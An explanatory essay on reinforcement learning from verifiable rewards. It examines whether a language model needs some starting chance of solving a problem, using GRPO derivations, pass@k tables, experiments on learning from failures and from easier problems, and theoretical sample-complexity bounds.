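# Whether reinforcement learning needs a model to already have some chance of being right, and what demonstrations add

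## How models are trained on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Most models that now reason at length through mathematics, science and programming have had a large amount of this training.

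If a model never solves a problem, RLVR has no correct attempt to make more likely. Many researchers conclude that a model needs some chance of success before this kind of training begins. The first success might come from something other than a demonstration, so RLVR could need early successes without needing experts, though some people conclude that experts must demonstrate every skill before a model can practise it.

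### What training changes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training language models, writes as

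$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36. The software draws one token at a time according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. For any question, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The probabilities of the correct responses add up to the model's pass rate on that question, written *p*, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

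Every kind of training changes this distribution. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a large model from the company Reflection, which was pretrained on 23.8 trillion.

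Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective dataset, with a large share of mathematics, code and text formatted as instructions. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. The Olmo team deliberately included worked reasoning in this stage, so a model can train on many worked solutions before the stage formally devoted to demonstrations.

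Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the showing. A demonstration is a worked solution, by a person or another model, and SFT trains the model to predict its text token by token. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) sets the goals of SFT and RLVR side by side. In slightly simplified notation, with *x* for a question, *y* for a response, *y*\* for a demonstrated one and *R* for the reward, they are

$$\text{SFT: maximize } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\right]\qquad \text{RLVR: maximize } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

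The two objectives differ in what they average over, as the subscripts show. SFT averages over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ that someone else wrote, so it can raise the probability of a solution that the model would almost never have produced. RLVR averages over responses drawn from the model $\pi_\theta$ itself, so it can directly reward only what the model has already written.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model. Strictly, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, but the term is also used loosely for SFT on the teacher's outputs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that initially scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on worked solutions from one of three commercial models raised its score to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher, while training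 on bare question–answer pairs raised it only to 3.4%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the worked solutions helped much less, giving scores of 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for the bare pairs.

### One step of RLVR

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training open models. Until then, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning to make responses more pleasing to people, training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict human preferences. Tulu 3 replaced the reward model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, summarises the procedure as a loop of sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. RLVR may revisit a problem hundreds or thousands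 of times, whereas SFT usually passes over its data once or twice.

Lambert's example problem asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. Suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two arrive at 77. The other six go wrong in assorted ways: one counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, another forgets 2 and gets 75, another stops before 19 and gets 58. A short program pulls the final number out of each attempt and compares it with 77, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. (The program looks at nothing else. An attempt whose two mistakes happened to cancel would also earn a 1.)

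Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, then compares the attempts at one problem, which it calls a group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores slightly more probable and those in attempts with negative scores slightly less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, even if it belongs to a clumsy step on the way to a right answer. Each adjustment is small, but over many rounds the pass rate on this problem might climb from a quarter to nearly one.

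If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every reward would have equalled the average and every score would have been zero. Reflection's engineers removed tasks from Beam's training when all or nearly all the attempts in a group got the same result.

Developers combine these methods. Beam went through a short SFT phase, mainly to teach it response formats and tool-use syntax, and then through reinforcement learning with more than 100 million attempts. The SFT demonstrations came from an earlier version of the same model and were filtered for correctness. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a longer sequence, in which SFT and reinforcement learning produce twelve specialist models and distillation then combines them into one. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers trained six specialist teachers with GRPO and a seventh, for software engineering, with SFT alone.

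### Pass rates and repeated attempts

The base model is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, whatever training came before. Its pass rate on a problem is the starting probability for that problem. If the model in the last example answers 77 in two of eight attempts, the estimate of *p* is 0.25.

A model with a low pass rate on a problem can still be likely to solve it at least once if it gets many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For one problem with independent attempts, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, where *p* is the pass rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which OpenAI's Codex model had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives the following pass@k values for these problems.

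| Pass rate *p* | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 60% | 80% |

Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. The second figure measures coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts.

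Nobody knows *p* exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that include at least one success. With ten attempts, two of them correct, pass@3 comes out at 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Plugging the estimate *p* = 0.2 into the simpler formula would have given 49%.

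Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model never solves a problem or only rarely does. Before reinforcement learning, Motif 3's developers estimated the pass rate on each candidate problem from four to eight attempts. A model with a true pass rate of 0.005 on a problem will fail all eight attempts about 96% of the time.

### Where the question arose

*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), the report that introduced GRPO, tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the model's majority-vote score, which is the share of problems where the most common final answer among *k* attempts is correct, but left pass@k unchanged.

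Training can make a model more likely to get the right answer by majority vote without making it much more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. If training shifts those shares to 50% and 25%, the right answer usually wins, but 64 attempts would almost certainly include a success both before and after training. The DeepSeek researchers attribute their result to training promoting correct responses that were already among the model's likely ones, rather than to a gain in underlying ability.

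The researchers said pass@k may have stayed flat because they trained only on questions from the model's own SFT stage and used a plain sampling method. Their rewards also came from a learned reward model, so the training was similar to RLVR but not strictly RLVR.

Seven months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By Lambert's account, these were the first models to succeed with this type of training, and the rest of the industry soon followed. This made the question much more pressing, because if reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, there is a limit to how much all that computing can improve it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the base model sets such a limit.

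### Four separate claims

Arguments on the subject tend to slide between four claims:

- RLVR needs some successes within its sampling budget, meaning the number of attempts that training can afford.
- RLVR only makes more frequent the solutions that the base model already produces.
- Demonstrations are the only way to supply successes that are missing.
- Each skill needs demonstrations of its own.

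The words "within its sampling budget" matter because a requirement of merely non-zero probability would exclude almost nothing. As Yue and colleagues note, even tokens picked uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. Actual budgets are far smaller. Beam's 100 million attempts went to a pool of nearly one million tasks, or about a hundred attempts per task if they were spread evenly. A hundred attempts will usually turn up a solution with a probability of one in fifty, but almost certainly not one with a probability of one in ten million.

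A model can learn from a problem through RLVR only if it sometimes solves it, but training on other problems can raise its pass rate on that one. Suppose a model multiplies two-digit numbers correctly 30% of the time and four-digit numbers once in ten million attempts. Training on the four-digit problems would be useless because the model would almost never produce a correct answer to reinforce. Training on the two-digit problems might make it so much more reliable at carrying that its four-digit pass rate rises to one in fifty, and RLVR could then work on the four-digit problems directly. The model would end up solving problems that were out of reach of its budget at the start, even though training reinforced only successes it had found and nobody demonstrated four-digit multiplication.

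Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. Pass@128 rose on those problems and also on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. On problems that pretraining had already covered, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but left pass@128 unchanged, much as in DeepSeekMath. Someone who thinks RLVR only amplifies existing abilities could answer that "close to zero" is not zero, and that the base model already had some chance of producing correct 15-operation solutions. The disagreement is then largely about how rare a solution must be to count as new.

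Demonstrations may not be the only way to supply the successes a model is missing. The model could also practice on easier problems, as in the multiplication example, make more attempts at each problem, or receive partial credit for incomplete answers. None of these is certain to work in a given case, but the need for successes does not by itself rule them out.

The claim that each skill needs its own demonstrations is stronger still, since even a model that needs demonstrations might apply what it learned from one set of them to other tasks. Beam offers some evidence that training on some tasks improves performance on others. Its reinforcement learning included no search or browsing tasks until 83% of the way through, yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 at the 27% mark to 57.9 at the 83% mark. This is weaker evidence about demonstrations,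 because Beam's short SFT phase had drawn on every training domain, presumably including web search. Ettinger and colleagues removed the SFT phase in a variant called RL-Zero, which starts reinforcement learning straight from the Olmo 3 base model, but this doesn't fully settle the question either, because the base model had already been trained on worked reasoning in mid-training.

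## Why a problem the model never solves teaches it nothing

The first of the four claims, that RLVR needs some successes within its sampling budget, follows from the formula for the training update, which also shows where the claim stops applying.

### The update for a right-or-wrong reward

Take one problem $x$, with a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The pass rate is then the average reward, $p=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $p$ fastest, which is the gradient of $p$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

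$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big].$$

In the policy gradient, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes response $y$ more probable. Wrong responses contribute nothing because their reward is 0, so the gradient is the average of this direction over correct responses, multiplied by $p$, the probability of a correct response.

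Computing the gradient of expected reward exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so training estimates it by averaging $R_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ over $N$ sampled attempts. If all $N$ attempts fail, every reward $R_i$ is zero, and so is the estimate.

GRPO replaces $R_i$ with the score from the prime-number example, known as the advantage: $A_i=(R_i-\bar R)/\sigma$, the reward minus the group's average, over the standard deviation. If $c$ of the $N$ attempts succeed, this works out to

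$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{N-c}{c}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{c}{N-c}}.$$

When one of sixteen attempts succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and gives each of the fifteen failures about −0.26. A rare success therefore already gets a lot of weight, and some newer objectives give it more. But when all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, $R_i-\bar R$ is zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is zero too, and the usual convention, described in *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), is to set all the advantages to zero. *Off-Context GRPO* calls the result a "learning cliff" and gets past it by giving the model hints or the opening of a solution during training.

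Many implementations also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. After a group of failures, that penalty can still move the parameters, but only back towards their starting values. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, warns that the penalty can keep the reported loss changing while the part of the update that depends on reward is zero. In Verma's first serious run, the task was so far beyond the base model that every attempt in every group failed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

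### How often a group gives any signal

A group is informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. For $N$ independent attempts, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, give the probability of this as

$$1-(1-p)^N-p^N.$$

A first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. A mixed result takes slightly longer, but the difference is negligible for hard problems.

| Pass rate *p* | Informative groups, *N* = 16 | Average attempts to first success | Attempts for a 90% chance of a success |
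|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 10 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 20 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 100 | 229 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,000 | 2,301 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 10,000 | 23,025 |

When the pass rate $p$ is below about 0.01, the share of informative groups is roughly $Np$, so a problem with a tenth of the pass rate gives about a tenth as many. At a pass rate of 0.0001, about one group in 625 would be informative.

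Uninformative groups are common in real runs. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with eight attempts at each problem. During roughly the first pass through the data, the share of groups in which all eight attempts failed peaked near 95%. After 1,000 steps that share had fallen to around 20%, but by then all eight attempts were succeeding in many other groups, and only about 20% of all attempts contributed to the gradient.

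A model can still learn when most training steps show zero reward. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 70% of steps showed none. The run looked so broken that Verma wrote the order to stop it, but the model was improving steadily from the remaining steps, which had groups of attempts that mixed right and wrong answers.

### Zero probability and measured zeros

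A pass rate is almost never exactly zero, because a model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability. It assigns each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is always positive because exponentials are. But the probability of a correct solution can still be hopelessly small. If a solution depends on six unusual steps, each of which the model takes one time in twenty, it will appear about once in 64 million attempts.

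A true zero chance of success comes from the settings around the model. Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens before picking one, which makes some responses impossible. A length limit can do the same. When Verma first trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every attempt before it finished, so more sampling would not have helped. Verma eventually raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, which cut off only about 3% of attempts, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

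If the model has some chance of solving a problem, whether it learns from that problem depends on how many attempts it gets. With a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 8 attempts has an 8% chance of being informative, while a group of 93 has a 61% chance. Li and colleagues gave some hard problems as many as 93 attempts without increasing the total, by taking attempts away from problems where they were less useful. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 2 to 4 points.

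A more common response is to throw the uninformative groups away. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system, keeps sampling problems until it has a full batch of groups with both right and wrong answers. This avoids diluting the update, but it doesn't help with the hardest problems. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, every problem still gets the same number of attempts, so the attempts at hard problems usually all fail and those problems drop out of training.

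The budget also limits what anyone can conclude from a measured pass rate of zero. If a model fails $n$ times out of $n$, the largest pass rate consistent with that at 95% confidence is the solution of $(1-p)^n=0.05$, or

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit on the pass rate is 31% after 8 failed attempts, 1.2% after 256, and 0.29% after 1,024. At a pass rate of 0.29%, about one in 22 groups of 16 attempts would still be informative. So a model could fail a problem 1,024 times in an evaluation and still learn from it through ordinary RLVR. The evaluation could not distinguish this case from a pass rate of one in a trillion.

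Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found 265 held-out problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed in all 256 attempts before training. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once in another 256 attempts. But it solved 43 of the 70 exactly once, which is weak evidence that training made them solvable, because a single success would be equally likely to fall in either round if the pass rate hadn't changed. The model solved only three problems five or more times. If the pass rate hadn't changed, five successes would all fall in the second round only about 3% of the time.

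### Learning from failures alone

GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail because it compares them only with each other. An algorithm could instead use a fixed standard, giving correct attempts +1 and wrong ones −1 without subtracting the group's average. After eight failures, it would change the parameters to make those eight responses less likely.

Penalizing a token does almost nothing for unlikely alternatives, because the boost goes mainly to likely ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a single token in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The penalty lowers that token's logit and raises the logits of all the others in proportion to the probability they already have.

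At some decisive step, a model might choose the wrong token A 70% of the time, the wrong token B almost 30% of the time, and the right token C 0.01% of the time. A small update that penalizes A raises B to about 31.3% and C to 0.0101%. An update of the same size that penalizes B lowers C to 0.0097%, because A gains so much. This drop in C is larger than the rise, but the model samples A more often than B, so over many samples the two effects almost exactly cancel.

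That cancellation is general. The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over everything the model might write. It follows that

$$-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]=p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]=\nabla p.$$

The left side is the average push from penalizing failures, and the middle is the average push from rewarding successes. They are equal, and both carry the factor $p$. On a problem with a pass rate near zero, penalties keep the parameters moving, but the movement is almost entirely noise. (This is exact only for very small updates on fresh samples. Real training takes larger steps and reuses each batch, so the two kinds of training can end up in different places.)

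A learned baseline eventually gives nearly the same result as GRPO. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward. At first the network may predict some success on a problem, so failures earn less than predicted and training pushes the model away from them. If the failures continue, the prediction should approach the reward for failing and the penalty should fade.

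Still, training on failures alone can work well. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH using only its wrong attempts. Because every reward was −1, a normalization step in their software would have set all the advantages to zero, so they had to switch it off. The table compares the result with GRPO and with training on correct attempts alone.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
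|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

Penalizing errors gained nearly as much single-attempt accuracy on MATH as GRPO did, without the loss in pass@256. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems.)

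This doesn't show that a model can learn from problems it never solves. The base model already solved 63% of MATH problems on a single attempt and nearly all of them within 256 attempts. When training makes a wrong answer less likely in such a model, the probability it loses has a good chance of going to a right answer. Zhu and colleagues say that the method refines existing knowledge rather than introducing new behaviour. They also tested mainly Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics, and saw performance decline when training on failures continued for hundreds of steps.

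Chen, Zheng and colleagues ran a more direct test. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, with a reward of −1 for each attempt, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. They calculated that a model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still has an 87% chance of failing eight times in a row. Much of the training set therefore probably consisted of problems with low but usable pass rates.

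*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) found evidence pointing the other way. Its analysis of GRPO's components showed that the main advantage over simpler methods came from discarding problems on which every response was wrong. We would expect this if the updates from such problems are mostly noise. I don't think either result settles what happens at very low pass rates, because neither separates rarely solved problems from practically unsolvable ones.

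### Successes on other problems

The policy gradient also explains how practice on two-digit multiplication could help with four-digit problems, since one set of parameters produces the answers to both. If training on other problems moves the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the pass rate on problem $x$ changes by about $\nabla p\cdot\Delta\theta$. Dividing by $p$ and using the policy gradient formula gives

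$$\frac{\Delta p}{p}\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big]\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

The relative change has no factor of $p$, so a low pass rate doesn't in itself make it smaller. It depends on whether the update also favours correct responses to $x$. If training on other problems raised a pass rate of one in a million by 10% per step, it would exceed 1% within 100 steps, even without any success on the problem itself. Such steady growth isn't guaranteed, and the change can be negative.

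*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) demonstrated this with a path-finding task. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of length ten, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a close variant of GRPO never found a correct path during training and did not improve.

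The experiments also included VinePPO, a method that restarts the model from intermediate steps and rewards steps that raise its chance of finishing correctly. None of the restarts succeeded either, so every step got zero credit.

Half the training problems were then made smaller, with five branches of length five. The model could sometimes solve these, and with the same algorithm it went on to solve the large graphs as well. Even a model trained only on the smaller graphs reached about 65% accuracy on the large ones.

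Not all easier problems helped. Graphs with only two branches didn't, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Graphs with very short branches didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a connection and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set and kept failing the hard half. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so nobody had to know in advance which ones were useful. But the experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and it needed some problems the model could already solve.

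*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when this kind of transfer helps. In its simplified model, a response begins with a choice of strategy, and training on one problem changes the preference for each strategy on another problem, depending on how similar the two problems' internal representations are. The pass rate on the new problem rises if the favoured strategy also works there, but if it doesn't, training can suppress the strategies that would have worked.

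In their experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 on BoxNet, a task outside mathematics, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The same training on Google's Gemma 3 raised pass@1024 on BoxNet but lowered pass@1. Across all the benchmarks, the most common result was a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@1024, so successes on some problems can also make the model less likely to solve others.

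## How much starting probability is needed in theory

In principle, training that reinforces successes can turn an answer the model gives one time in a million into one it gives almost every time. The main difficulty is the number of attempts needed to find that answer often enough to reinforce it, and several theorems give rough estimates of that number.

### What ideal training would do with a rare success

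When training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the base model, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works through this objective for right-or-wrong rewards. Exactly one distribution maximizes it:

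$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ and that of every wrong response by $1/Z$. The $Z$ cancels when we take the odds of a correct answer:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the starting probability is 0.000001 and $\beta=0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal pass rate is 2.2%. With $\beta=0.05$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the optimal pass rate is 99.8%.

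Halving $\beta$ matters so much because the penalty for always answering correctly is at least $\beta\log(1/p)$, and $\log(1/p)$ is 13.8 here. This minimum penalty is 0.69 at $\beta=0.05$, which is less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but 1.38 at $\beta=0.1$, which is more. Since the penalty grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, a slightly smaller $\beta$ would make even a one-in-a-trillion answer worth amplifying.

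The optimum also keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as in the base model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model with every wrong answer filtered out. Training may not reach this optimum in practice. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the filtered distribution exactly, lowering $\beta$ pushes the network towards a handful of correct responses.

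The formula describes only where training should end. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized procedure that repeats this optimization, using the latest model as the reference each time. With $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of passing by $e$. Fourteen exact rounds would raise a pass rate of one in a million above 50%, and twenty would raise it to 99.8%.

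But an exact round requires knowing which responses are correct. A real learner has to sample, and at this pass rate it needs a million attempts on average to see one success. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, Huang and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to the base model's "response coverage" is enough. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is the average of $1/p$ over the training problems. One hard problem can dominate that average. If 99 problems have a pass rate of 0.5 and the hundredth has a pass rate of one in a million, the average is about 10,000.

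### A lower bound on the search

A cleverer algorithm might avoid the search. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in the worst case it can't. They define the coverage coefficient as

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the optimum raises the probability of any response. For one problem with a right-or-wrong reward, this is $p^*/p$. In the example above it is about 21,600 at $\beta=0.1$ and 998,000 at $\beta=0.05$, so as $\beta$ shrinks it approaches $1/p$, the average number of attempts needed for a success.

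The theorem concerns a simplified model,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta},$$

in which $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing a response and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ adjustable weights. This is a bit like training only the last layer of a network. The learner can choose any weights of length at most 1, sample responses from the resulting model, and ask a checker for their rewards. It sees $\phi(x,y)$ only for responses that it has sampled. The theorem also assumes that rewards differ by at most 1 and that some choice of weights gives the optimum.

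Suppose an algorithm learns a near-optimal model in every case of this kind with a coverage coefficient of at most $C^*$ and at most $Y$ possible responses. Then it must either ask the checker about at least $Y/8$ responses or draw a number of samples of order

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C^*\right\}.$$

Checking an eighth of all possible responses is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ responses of 20 tokens. The first term in the braces has no effect on the bound if $d$ is at least $\beta^{-3}$. The second term can make the bound weaker than the coefficient alone would. At $\beta=0.05$ that term is about 22,000, so the bound is only of that order even if the coefficient is close to a million.

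The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden high-reward response, $y^*$, that the base model rarely produces. Other weights make $y^*$ likely only if they point in almost the same direction as the right weights $\theta^*$, with $\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle\ge 1-\beta$. The learner can try one direction after another, but in a high-dimensional space almost every direction is nearly at right angles to $\theta^*$, so the number of tries grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Or it can sample from the base model until $y^*$ turns up, which takes a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient. It can't use the features of $y^*$ to guide the search because it gets them only after sampling $y^*$.

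The problem is hard because of computation rather than a shortage of feedback. Foster and colleagues describe an existing algorithm, XPO, that needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ reward checks to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, however poor the base model's coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few checks, and the number of samples it draws is polynomial in the coverage coefficient.

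A demonstration of $y^*$ would end the search at once, but easier problems or credit for getting close might do so too, and the construction includes neither. Smaller graphs were the easier problems that helped in Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiment. The theorem therefore supports the claim that RLVR needs early successes, but it doesn't show that only demonstrations can supply them.

### Feedback before the final answer

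*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a similar bound in a setting closer to how language models write. The model produces a response of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options, and only one response is correct. If the base model gives that response probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can raise the probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as $1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon$. For a model that guesses at random, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, so the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the response.

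Across a whole set of problems, the number of final-answer checks needed depends on the problems where the base model is weakest. Suppose the model gives the correct response at least a 1% probability on nine problems in ten and does no better than random guessing on the rest. Reducing the error rate to 15% then takes a number of checks that scales with 100, but reducing it below 10% can take a number that scales with $k^N$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier and prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm limited to the base model and final-answer checks can do much better.

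They also prove that better pretraining can't always get around it. In the worst case, with too few labelled examples, every pretraining method leaves the model guessing at random on the hardest problems. With enough examples to avoid this, ordinary pretraining already reaches the target error rate. So in the worst case, reinforcement learning on final answers is either impractical or unnecessary. Real problems are often easier, because they have many correct solutions and share steps with one another. The proof also assumes fixed features, whereas real training changes how a model represents a problem.

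This barrier disappears if the checker marks each token as the model writes it, because the model can find each correct token before moving on to the next. The number of checks then grows with $Nk$ instead of $k^N$. For a 20-token response with ten choices per token, that means 200 instead of $10^{20}$. The base model needs only a reasonable chance of choosing the next correct token after a correct beginning. Foster and colleagues prove a related result in which token-by-token coverage replaces coverage of whole responses, under the extra assumption that the model can represent the optimum as a sequence of token choices.

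However, the checker in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem compares each partial response with the one correct response. Whoever builds it must already have the solution or some other way to recognize a correct beginning, and querying it token by token effectively reveals a demonstration. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use one reference solution per task to reward progress segment by segment. They report gains on extremely hard mathematics problems where rewarding only final answers made no progress. Some checkers contain much less of the solution. A formal proof checker can reject an invalid step without having a complete proof, although a valid step may still not lead to one.

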